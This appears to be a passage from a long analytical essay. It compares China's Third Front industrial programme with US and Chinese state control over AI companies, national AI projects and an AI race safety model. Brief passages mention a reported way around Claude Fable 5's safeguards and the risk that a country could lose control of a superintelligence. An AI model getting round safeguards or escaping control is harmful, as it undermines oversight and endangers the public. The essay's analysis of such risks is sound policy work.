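In April 1964 the Chinese General Staff reported that most of the country's industry was in fourteen large coastal cities, which an enemy could attack from the air. Mao proposed dividing the country into three zones. The First Front would be the coast and the northwest, the Second Front would lie behind the coast, and the Third Front would be a base for heavy industry in the mountains of the southwest. China could retreat there and go on fighting if it lost the coast.

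Deng and the economic planners were instead drafting a five-year plan that put food, clothing and other everyday needs first, and according to Meyskens they gave Mao only partial support. Then in early August the United States accused North Vietnam of attacking its ships in the Gulf of Tonkin. On 7 August Congress authorised President Lyndon Johnson to use force. Five days later Premier Zhou Enlai approved a steelworks, coal mines and three railways in the southwest. A report on 19 August ruled out new industrial projects in fifteen large cities and called for factories, universities and research institutes to move inland.

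Scholars disagree about how much Mao exploited the danger. In *The Third Front* (1988), the economist Barry Naughton described the programme as a response to a perceived external threat and said it had broad support among national leaders. Meyskens, who could use documents published later, argues that Mao used international tension to overcome his colleagues' resistance. Mao also accused several of them of sidelining him, and in January 1965 he gave the five-year plan to a new committee that excluded Deng and Liu.

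The dates support part of each account. Mao pressed his colleagues for about three months but won their firm support only within days of the American escalation. This is unusually clear evidence that a foreign threat changed a specific economic decision. But Mao had wanted to revive rapid industrialisation anyway, and the threat helped him do it.

Where China built factories also depended partly on which country it feared more. It began building in the southwest, when the Americans in Vietnam seemed the greater danger, and later shifted its focus to the northwest as its fear of the Soviet Union grew.

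### What the Third Front cost

The Third Front programme used about 15 million workers and cost more than the first five-year plan and the Great Leap combined, according to Meyskens. The state moved nearly 400 enterprises from coastal cities. Fan and Zou (2017), in *Industrialization from Scratch*, report an estimate that about 40 per cent of national industrial investment went to the Third Front region, which had about a fifth of the population. Batson (2020), in *China’s security fears and the Cold War economy*, counts all investment rather than only industrial investment, measures it for whole provinces, and finds that the targeted provinces' share rose from 30 per cent or less to around 50 per cent.

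Only some of this money went directly into weapons. In a note to his 1988 article, Naughton says armaments production took 11 per cent of state investment at its peak, between 1969 and 1971. Most of the rest of the Third Front was steelworks, railways, power stations and machinery plants, which a country at war would also need.

Planners wanted the factories dispersed, hidden and close to mountains, with some in caves. This made them very expensive to run. The No. 2 Automobile Works was spread over several valleys in Hubei province and made very few trucks there. A bearing factory in Gansu had to bring in drinking water by lorry because its own water was contaminated. In all, 2,100 workers died building the railway between Chengdu and Kunming, and builders later abandoned about a quarter of the original line.

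Naughton writes in *The “Third Front” after Sixty Years* that many plants produced nothing and that the programme never provided any concrete military benefit. He recalls a Chinese economist lamenting in the early 1980s that the country had wasted 100 billion yuan on it, more than half of China's output in 1965.

The decision may still have been reasonable even though it brought no military benefit, just as buying fire insurance is reasonable even if the house never burns down. The Soviet Union had moved more than a third of the arms industry in its western regions eastward in 1941 and 1942. Naughton's stronger objection is that small, half-finished plants might not have helped much after a nuclear attack.

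Fan and Zou tried to measure the Third Front's long-term economic effects. The effects of factories on local wealth are usually hard to isolate because governments may build them in places that were already promising. Third Front planners, however, chose sites for their rugged terrain and existing railways, so Fan and Zou could compare places that got factories with similar places that did not, for instance because the railway had reached them slightly too late.

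They found that the factories helped private manufacturing nearby. Where Third Front plants employed an extra 1 per cent of local workers in 1985, the share of workers in private manufacturing was 2.1 percentage points higher in 2004. Local private firms were also about 10 per cent more productive. But the region was much less productive than the rest of the country, and the factories did not have a stronger effect in poorer places. The published version, *Industrialization from scratch* (Fan and Zou, 2021), concludes that the programme reduced regional inequality but probably made the economy as a whole less efficient.

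China's response to the threat of war is a problem for Cliff's claim that military competition has the same effects as commercial competition. Commercial competition puts producers with high costs at a disadvantage, but Chinese planners accepted higher costs because they wanted factories that could survive bombing. The threat of war led them to build more heavy industry, but in places where it produced less.

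### Deng changes the forecast

On 4 June 1985 Deng told the party's Military Commission that China would cut its army by a million men. In *Speech At An Enlarged Meeting of the Military Commission* (1985), he said the leaders had once believed war was "inevitable and imminent", and had based many of their decisions on this belief, including the decision to scatter industry in the mountains. He now thought that only the United States and the Soviet Union could start a world war, and that neither dared to because each could destroy the other and both had suffered setbacks abroad.

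Deng asked the generals to wait for better equipment. He said China had to build a strong economy first and could then afford to spend more on the army. He expected to more than quadruple national output by the end of the century, and everything else had to come second to economic growth.

Some of the cuts had other causes. Deng said the army was so overstaffed that it would have been hard to command in a war, and that it would have needed cutting even if the international situation got worse. His view of the threat also suited policies he already preferred. In 1963, when the danger was growing, he had wanted to concentrate on agriculture and the coast. He later played down the danger of war when he wanted to concentrate on growth, much as Mao had stressed it when he wanted a new industrial drive. But Deng was not merely using the forecast as an excuse, because the Gulf of Tonkin crisis had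 persuaded him to support a programme he did not want.

### What happened to investment

The table's figures come from Cheremukhin and colleagues. From 1978 onwards, the investment shares match those in the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Gross Domestic Product by Expenditure Approach*. Investment here includes buildings, equipment and additions to stocks of goods. Most of what the table leaves out is government consumption.

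| Year | Investment (per cent of output) | Household consumption | Defence | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 25 | 62 | 6.1 | End of the first five-year plan |
| 1959 | 43 | 48 | 4.7 | Great Leap Forward |
| 1962 | 15 | 71 | 6.2 | Recovery from famine; war with India |
| 1964 | 24 | 62 | 6.3 | Third Front begins |
| 1966 | 31 | 56 | 6.4 | War in Vietnam; Cultural Revolution begins |
| 1968 | 25 | 63 | 6.7 | Political turmoil at home |
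| 1971 | 34 | 53 | 8.2 | Highest defence share after 1955 |
| 1978 | 38 | 49 | 5.6 | Economic reform begins |
| 1982 | 32 | 52 | 4.1 | Government holds investment down |
| 1985 | 38 | 52 | 3.2 | Deng announces the troop cut |

Defence spending roughly followed the leaders' fear of war. Its share of output rose in the late 1960s as relations with the Soviet Union deteriorated, and fell after 1971 as relations with the United States improved. It rose again briefly in 1979, when China fought a war with Vietnam.

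After 1978 defence's share of output fell mainly because the economy grew. Allowing for inflation, China spent about 9 per cent more on defence in 1985 than in 1978, while its output nearly doubled. Cheremukhin and colleagues averaged the two main sources for the 1980s, which differ by up to half, so the exact level is uncertain.

Investment followed a different pattern. It rose when the Third Front began, as Cliff's theory would predict. It then fell during the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against opponents in the party, although the leaders feared war no less than before. After 1971, defence's share of output fell while investment's share rose.

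The government tried to change this. The Chinese economist Ma (1983), in *New strategy for China's economy*, wrote that the plan for 1981 to 1985 would further lower accumulation in favour of consumption to raise living standards. Investment fell to 32 per cent of output in 1982, but in 1985 it was back at its 1978 level of 38 per cent.

Most of the increase in 1985 came from larger stocks of goods, which can change sharply from year to year. Buildings and equipment alone took 29 per cent of output that year, compared with 30 per cent in 1978. Over those seven years, the defence share fell by more than two-fifths. So even on the figures most favourable to Cliff, China kept investing at almost the same rate while its leaders became much less afraid of war.

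### What kept investment high

Exports were probably too small in 1985 for competition for export markets to have replaced military competition as an explanation for investment across the whole economy. They had grown from under 5 per cent of output in 1978 to 9 per cent in 1985, but imports had grown faster and reached 14 per cent. The resulting trade deficit let China consume a larger share of its output without investing less. Exports later reached about a third of output, in 2005, but investment had already risen to 43 per cent of output in 1993, when exports were only 15 per cent.

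Domestic incentives better explain the early 1980s. Kornai's theory predicts that state enterprises will keep asking for new projects in peacetime because they do not bear their losses. The rebound after 1982 fits this, but national totals cannot show whether it came from enterprises that wanted to expand or from leaders who wanted growth. Deng's target for national output gave officials a reason to approve more projects.

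High investment no longer required the same sacrifice. Between 1978 and 1985 the prices farmers received rose 67 per cent, while factory prices rose 12 per cent. This was the reverse of what Preobrazhensky had recommended for the Soviet Union. Farm output rose more than half. Household consumption roughly doubled after inflation, even though its share of output rose only about three percentage points.

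Cliff's supporters could reply that the rivalry had not ended. Deng said that economic strength, science and technology had an outstanding role in worldwide competition. Naughton finds a military motive in some of the reforms. The state moved 20,000 army engineers to the new economic zone at Shenzhen, near Hong Kong. Military electronics firms from the Third Front opened branches there, where they could get foreign technology more easily.

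This reply is partly right, but as with Soviet industrialisation, the theory becomes hard to test if almost any investment can count as preparation for war. The Chinese figures better fit the narrower claim that fear of attack affected how much the country spent on its army and where it built its factories much more than how much it invested in total.

Hilferding's view that rulers decide what an economy is for also fits much of the Chinese record, since the largest changes came when power moved between Mao and his colleagues. Mao's death in 1976 brought in new leaders, and the effect of that change is hard to separate from the effect of China's new view of the threat.

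The army eventually got its money, and by 2012 China was spending almost five times as much on defence, adjusted for inflation, as in 1985, though this was only 1.2 per cent of its output.

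## How far the United States and China have taken control of AI

In 1985 the Chinese state owned most of the country's industry, but the companies that now build China's leading AI models are largely private, like their American competitors. By late 2026 neither government had taken over a leading AI company, but both had gained influence over who could use the companies' models, when and how.

In 2024 analysts of AI policy began to use the term "soft nationalisation" for growing state control over a private firm's decisions without a change of owner. They argued that the American government was unlikely to seize AI companies outright. Some belonged to corporations worth over a trillion dollars, which would fight a takeover in the courts and in Congress. Many officials also thought that competition between private firms had put the country ahead. The government would instead use one power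 after another as its worries about national security grew, and take full ownership only as a last resort.

Those powers run roughly from weak to strong:

1. Reporting: companies have to tell the government what they are building.
2. Testing before release: officials can examine a model before customers get it.
3. Control of release: officials can delay a model or restrict who uses it.
4. Directed use: the government decides what a model may do, at least in its own work.
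5. Part-ownership: the government holds shares.
6. Full ownership: the government holds the whole company.

The order is approximate. A small shareholding may give a state less influence than the power to block a release, and the German state directed private firms in the First World War without owning them.

Governments can also give up these powers. In 2023 President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry to meet defence needs, to make developers report their safety tests and large computing clusters. Donald Trump scrapped Biden's AI policies when he returned to office in January 2025, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

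### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The American AI company Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Defense Department and was the first developer of frontier AI (the most capable systems at a given time) to put its models on classified government networks. Its terms prohibited using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and the company refused the day before, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

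The department had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to change Anthropic's terms, according to *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, a former engineer at a leading AI company. In the end it excluded the company instead. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later his department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Contractors also could not use them in work for the department.

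Hegseth had applied the label under two different laws, and two courts reached opposite results, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation in March and struck it down on 27 August. She found that the law, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, did not cover a company enforcing its contract in good faith, and that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. The Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which Lin considered inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

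On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The second law covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the company's motives. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now apply the label to any contractor that enforced terms officials disliked. The National Law Review adds that the label might even apply to a software supplier able to cut off a customer who had not paid.

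Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree to a rehearing because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

In court, the department argued that Anthropic might stop Claude from doing work the department considered authorised and necessary; its case did not rest on anything China had done. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed in June, refers more clearly to foreign rivals. It requires national security agencies to make sure that no company can disable or alter an AI system they depend on without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts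 with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. Trump's reasons were that bureaucracy had slowed the military's adoption of AI while competitors kept developing theirs, and that the country needed a "decisive and enduring AI advantage".

The dispute redirected military spending more than it slowed AI. In May the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Under the June memorandum, agencies were then to adopt the newest models from several suppliers more quickly. Anthropic says the ban has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. But the appeals court noted reports that investors had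 valued the company at over $900 billion since the exclusion, so Anthropic could probably still pay for research.

Jhallard argues that coercion would do more damage if the government went further. In the essay's invented scenario, officials force Anthropic to retrain Claude without its restrictions. Senior researchers leave, the rest work more slowly and investors become nervous. The government then has to guarantee Anthropic's debts and ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind its competitors. The government never actually forced Anthropic to retrain Claude, so the company's rising value does not refute this argument.

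The exclusion was also incomplete. In early June there were reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's most capable model, Mythos, to look for weaknesses in Chinese computer networks. The 180 days had not run out, so this may not have broken the removal order. But it suggests that rivalry with China made Anthropic's models more valuable to the government and the company's restrictions harder to accept.

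### Early access and the restriction of Fable 5

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on access to new models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the NSA's director uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". These partners are selected early users, so the public may have to wait longer.

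An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The final scheme is voluntary, and its text rules out using it to create a licensing requirement, but it may be less voluntary in practice. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, several AI executives reportedly believe the government now expects early access and regular consultation before a major launch.

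The order's main stated purpose was to protect computer systems from attack, but it also explains why the government asked for so little. In its opening lines, Trump attributes American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and he soon mentions "global AI dominance". Staying ahead of other countries was therefore a reason to control AI development less.

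The government soon took a stronger step by temporarily restricting access to Claude Fable 5, a public version of Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic had at first given Mythos only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software, because of what the model could do in a cyberattack. The government believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's cloud business, which hosts AI models, had reportedly alerted officials. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. The government did not publish its evidence.

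This is the clearest American example of control over a model's release. The order signed that month gave nobody the power to block a model, and The Cairo Review describes officials, intelligence agencies and companies improvising a decision. The stated reason was misuse. The Cairo Review also raises the possibility that Chinese actors had gained access to Mythos's abilities, but describes this as unlikely to have been the main reason.

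The restriction kept users from a finished model but did not stop Anthropic from training the next one. It also made American models less competitive, because foreign customers who fear that Washington may cut off their access have a reason to choose a Chinese model they can download and run themselves.

### Shares, promises and a task force

In June Trump said he wanted to discuss the government taking a financial stake in AI companies, to "create almost a partnership with the American public". OpenAI then reportedly offered the government 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), which collects these reports, treats the idea as Trump demanding a cut from companies he might otherwise attack.

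In July the government's 5 per cent stake in OpenAI was still a proposal. It would give the government a share of the profits but, by itself, little say in what OpenAI built. Trump said he wanted to share the industry's wealth, and he did not present the stake as a way to compete with China. The government had already taken a stake in the chip maker Intel, so owning part of an AI company would not be a complete break with its policy.

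Full government ownership has gone no further than a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, which refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" if developers approach artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The Cairo Review interprets this as emergency planning, not near-term policy.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so it gives the government less power than Biden's reporting rule did. By December it was too recent to have had a measurable effect.

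Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The force's task is to coordinate the government's work so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", in Trump's words, quoted in RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026). Its other members include the Pentagon's technology chief and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. On 5 November the Justice Department set up its own task force to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraud, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

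A coordinating body might eventually help the government control companies, but Trump said the Force's purpose was to stay ahead. The Force's course may also change, since the Democrats won majorities in the November elections and may investigate the companies' dealings with the administration.

### How Beijing steers private companies

The Chinese government started with more power over its AI companies than the US government did, and has used it differently. Developers have to register their models. Officials can also apply data rules and cybersecurity reviews, or tell a company directly what they want. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering", since a government with this much influence over a firm has less need to buy or seize it.

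Computing power is one of the strongest of these tools. AI developers need huge numbers of specialised chips, and Chinese firms are short of them. The agency in charge of the largest state-owned companies has pushed them to invest in more computing capacity. The current five-year plan also provides for the government to buy and lease computing services and to manage computing capacity nationally. A private company that needs this capacity has good reason to follow the state's priorities. Such state investment probably speeds up the companies that benefit from it.

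One of those priorities is "AI Plus", a programme to use AI in manufacturing, health care, scientific research and government services. The policy researcher Kyle Chan (2026) told a congressional committee in April, in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, that Chinese policymakers want AI mainly as a tool for the whole economy and are less interested in racing to build artificial general intelligence, a system that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. He argues that AI Plus shifts effort from building the most powerful model to using good models widely.

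It is hard to tell how far this was a free choice, because Chan also points to shortages of chips and capital. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. A country that cannot match its rival's spending on the largest models may decide to compete at something else.

Foreign rivalry explains China's drive to make its own chips more directly. China had planned since 2014 to become a leader in every major part of the chip industry by 2030. Chan says two rounds of American restrictions, the first under Trump and the second in 2022 and 2023, made self-sufficiency a much higher priority. The American company Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023. By 2025 Chinese chips had nearly 41 per cent, and Huawei made about half of those.

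China's chips are expensive to make because it cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Its factories use older machines and repeat the printing step several times, which ruins more chips and raises the cost of each good one. Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by connecting hundreds of them, which uses more electricity. As in the Third Front, the government accepts higher costs for production that an enemy cannot stop, though the threat is now trade restrictions rather than bombing.

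Chan thinks the American restrictions slowed Chinese AI in the short term but may speed up Chinese chip-making in the longer term. Switching to domestic chips probably also burdens Chinese developers, who have to adapt their software to less capable hardware. However, the restrictions would have left them short of Nvidia's best chips even if Beijing had not promoted domestic ones.

Since 2024, Beijing has also campaigned against what it calls "involution", destructive competition inside China in which firms keep cutting prices until hardly any of them make a profit. The best-known targets are the solar panel and electric car industries. Like the Staffordshire pottery owners, firms in a price war may welcome a rule that binds all their competitors. Competition among Chinese AI companies remains intense, and the government has reasons to want it to continue.

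### Why Beijing might avoid a takeover

Chinese leaders could probably nationalise an AI company faster than American leaders could, but they might damage what they wanted to control. The companies rely on commercial customers, exchanges with researchers abroad, and a small number of highly skilled engineers, many of whom could find work elsewhere. The Cairo Review argues that a nationalised company could fall behind, even with plenty of computing power from the state, because it could lose its best people and spend its time satisfying officials.

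Chinese policy documents support this reading. In them, officials promise private firms access to computing power, and researchers better pay and freedom to move between companies and institutes. A 2025 law also reaffirmed the place of private business in the economy. Such promises are easy to make, but they suggest that officials know what they could lose.

The Cairo Review expects Beijing to consider harsher measures if an indispensable company resisted guidance, if a model caused a serious accident, or if war threatened over Taiwan. Beijing might also consider them if there were evidence that American companies had developed dangerously capable AI while China still depended on private firms with other priorities. Even then, the government would probably begin with tighter licensing and direct instructions.

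State power over companies is also a poor guide to how closely they work with the armed forces. China's military has long wanted to use AI, but The Cairo Review finds no evidence that the leading Chinese AI companies are deeply involved in military work. Several American companies are deeply involved, although the US government has much less power to compel them.

### What control has done to the pace

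For each measure, the table gives the government's stated reason and the apparent effect. Few of the effects have been measured, so the last column is a judgement.

| Measure | Stated reason | Rivalry given as a reason? | Effect on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: exclusion of Anthropic | The company might stop Claude from doing authorised work | Not directly | Redirected military purchases |
| US: June memorandum | Keeping the armed forces ahead, with AI that no company can switch off | Yes | Speeds up military use |
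| US: voluntary early access | Defence against cyberattacks | Yes, partly as a reason to avoid strict rules | May delay some releases by up to 30 days |
| US: restriction of Fable 5 | A way around the model's safeguards | No | Delayed the use of a finished model |
| US: proposed public stakes | Sharing the industry's wealth | No | None by July |
| US: September accord | Companies would police themselves | Not in the reported terms | Too early to tell |
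| US: Super Intelligence Force | Keeping America in the lead | Yes | Meant to speed up development |
| China: model registration | Combining development with security | Not directly | May delay some releases |
| China: state computing capacity | Growth and self-reliance | Partly | Speeds up firms that get access |
| China: AI Plus | Using AI throughout the economy | Not mainly | Redirects effort towards practical uses |
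| China: domestic chips | Ending dependence on foreign suppliers | Yes | Costly at first, but makes later progress more secure |

The only measure that clearly held back an AI model was the restriction of Fable 5, which the government justified by citing the risk of misuse. When officials cited a foreign rival, they usually wanted AI sooner or a supply that nobody could cut off. Stated reasons are weak evidence, as Judge Lin's ruling shows, but these mostly fit what the governments did.

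Bukharin expected competition between states to produce as much centralisation as possible. So far, the United States and China have also treated rivalry as a reason to leave AI companies in private hands, because they think private companies innovate faster. A government under strong pressure to compete can therefore respond by controlling an industry less. Bukharin could still be right, since Germany introduced most of its wartime controls only after the fighting began.

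That could change if either country misreads the other. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts see the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as proof that Washington will not let a company's values limit a strategic technology. American analysts often describe Chinese companies as effectively nationalised. If each government believes the other has turned its AI companies into a weapons programme, each will have a stronger reason to take control of its own.

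## Whether a single national AI project would slow the race

A government that merged its AI companies would end most of the competition among them. Companies worry about falling behind if they are more careful than their competitors, so a merger could make AI development slower and safer. But the merged project would still have foreign rivals, and the merger might alarm them.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

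In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which listed the safeguards it would need as its models became more capable. The company pledged to pause development if a model was about to reach a new capability level before the safeguards were ready. It dropped this pledge in February 2026.

Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the more careful ones would find it harder to study how to make it safe. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. The Staffordshire pottery owners reasoned similarly about working hours, and Anthropic favours a similar remedy, in which outside bodies would judge the safety of every leading developer and countries would align their rules.

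In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but only while it believes it has a "significant lead". It will also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. In other cases, the company says it would "strongly consider pausing", but it does not promise to.

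The change was smaller than it looked. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old policy had a clause letting Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was reaching the same level without equivalent ones. They had already doubted that the company would ever pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have believed Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

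Anthropic had reasons besides competition. When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) said that tests often could not show whether a model had reached a new level and that the political climate was against regulation. It also cited the research organisation RAND, which had found that protecting models from the most capable state hackers was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

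A national project could get that help more easily, and it would have no American competitors. But Anthropic's promise to delay depends on its lead over every competitor, so a Chinese company close behind could still end the delay.

### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project with several competing ones. The research group expects a merger to reduce racing among Western developers, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still compete, as Soviet enterprises competed for steel. The government could also restrain several companies through regulation instead of merging them. And competition sometimes makes companies safer by giving them a reason to expose each other's faults and publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

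The effect on rivalry with China is harder to predict. A merged project would have more computing power than any one company, so it might get far enough ahead of China to be able to slow down. Suppose a merger increased the American lead from six months to twelve. The project could use the extra six months for safety work and still keep its original lead. But if China merged its own companies in response and caught up by six months, the American lead would return to six months, with no extra time for safety.

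Forethought gives several reasons why the lead might not grow. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less innovative. China might try to slow it down, for instance by blockading Taiwan, which is central to AI chip production. Better security would make the project's models harder to steal, but China would also have a stronger reason to steal them.

A longer lead might not result in a pause either. Politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it hard to stop and explain that the lead was now long enough. This problem would come from domestic politics, so it could persist even if China fell further behind.

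Forethought's best guess is that a merger would probably intensify the race with China and do more harm than good, but its main worry is the concentration of power. With only one project, there might be nobody outside it with both the expertise to notice wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. The government could set rules to limit the project's power, but a later government could weaken them. Forethought says it is very uncertain and that nobody should be confident a merger would be good.

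### What rivals would do about a large lead

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast that the American government would eventually run a project to build superintelligence. He expected superintelligence to give its owner complete military dominance, and he thought China was still a serious competitor. In November that year, a congressional commission on relations with China recommended an AI programme like the Manhattan Project.

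Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions behind a single national AI project are reasons not to start it. If superintelligence would let the United States dominate everyone else, China and Russia would have to treat the project as a threat to their survival. They might attack data centres or chip factories before it succeeded, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited.

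They see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. Rivals might not understand what was at stake, but the case for racing assumes that they do. The project might stay secret, but its size makes that unlikely. Or rivals might believe they could win, but that requires a close race, which the United States might lose. So a long lead would give an American project time to be careful, but it would also give China more reason to attack it.

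Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, so the comparison might alarm readers in Beijing or Moscow.

Even a country that won the race might lose control of its superintelligence. If it kept control, the small group in charge would have so much power that democracy might not survive. Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a trust dilemma. Suppose a country values mutual restraint at 4, mutual racing at 2, and holding back while its rival races at 0. If racing alone is worth 5, it should race whatever its rival does, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If racing alone is worth only 3, it faces a trust dilemma and should hold back if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will do the same.

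These invented figures illustrate the disagreement. A government that expects to control superintelligence, keep its democracy and avoid a war will value winning alone more highly, and then it won't hold back, however much it trusts its rivals. Katzke and Futerman's argument will convince only governments that think winning would endanger the winner.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also expect rivals to respond with sabotage. They describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each country holds back from a bid for dominance because it knows the others would disrupt the attempt. They think this could be stable if countries made clear what would provoke them, built data centres far from cities and let outsiders see more of what happened inside. They oppose bids for dominance but still want countries to compete by making their own chips and using AI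 in their armed forces.

Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered this kind of attack in the early 1960s, to cripple China's nuclear programme. It did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. One case cannot show what China would do about superintelligence, but it suggests that a country can fear a rival's project and still decide that attacking it is too risky. The danger is greater if the countries are already close to war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

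A foreign government would have much the same reason to sabotage a private company close to superintelligence as a state project. Hendrycks and colleagues say that corporations are already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects". But nationalisation would change how the work looked from abroad. A company can plausibly say it wants customers, whereas a government that took over its whole AI industry to beat China would have made that aim public.

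### Public ownership for domestic reasons

Other writers want public ownership for reasons that have little to do with China. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, published by Schneier and Sanders in August 2026, proposed that the government take over the two companies if investors abandoned them. National laboratories would develop the models, and public utilities would run the data centres. The laboratories could also end what Schneier and Sanders call "dueling training runs", in which companies train ever larger models to impress investors. The public would pay only for training worth its cost.

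A single national AI project would remove the kind of pressure Marx described, but the relief would last only if the government did not mind falling behind China. Schneier and Sanders mention Chinese companies only as competitors that give away models nearly as good as American ones, which makes it hard for OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a profit. They consider the pursuit of artificial general intelligence fanciful, so in their view a country that dropped out of that race would lose very little. But if Aschenbrenner is right about the military value of artificial general intelligence, a public laboratory would come under pressure to resume the large training runs.

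In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) wants the government to use the Defense Production Act to seize AI companies without compensation. He objects to a few wealthy men controlling a technology that could destroy jobs or even kill everyone, and to the industry's growing role in the national security agencies. He calls this a question of sovereignty. But confiscation would give the technology to a government that includes those agencies. Unless confiscation changed what the agencies wanted AI for, they would still have a reason to compete with other states.

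In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes all forms of government ownership, including Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the public own half of the large AI companies and the shareholdings that Trump administration officials had discussed. Thierer argues that an industry discovers which ideas work through competition, while officials would have to guess. He also argues that government control would endanger national competitiveness, among other things.

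If Thierer is right, nationalisation would slow American AI by making the project inefficient. The slowdown would help with safety only if the government accepted losing some of its lead. If it wanted to stay ahead, it would have less time for safety than the private companies had.

### A model of the trade-off

The mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, helps show when fewer competitors would make an AI race safer. Each of *n* teams has a capability *x* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

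A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is enmity, the amount a team loses when a rival wins instead. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Each team knows its own capability, but knows only that each rival's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

Suppose all the teams follow the same rule for choosing safety, and one of them considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount *d*.

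1. In the cases where it would have won anyway, its chance of a safe victory falls by *d*. The expected cost is *d* times its chance of winning.
2. In a few cases it now beats a rival that would have narrowly beaten it. That rival is about as capable and as safe as it is, so the team exchanges a payoff of *s*(1 − *e*) for one of *s*. It gains *es*.
3. The rivals' scores are spread evenly upwards from zero, so raising its own score by *d* increases its chance of beating all of them by a proportion of about (*n* − 1)*d* / (*x* − *s*).
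4. At the best level of safety the gain equals the cost, so *es*(*n* − 1) = *x* − *s*. Rearranging gives *s* = *x* / (1 + *e*(*n* − 1)), with a maximum of 1.

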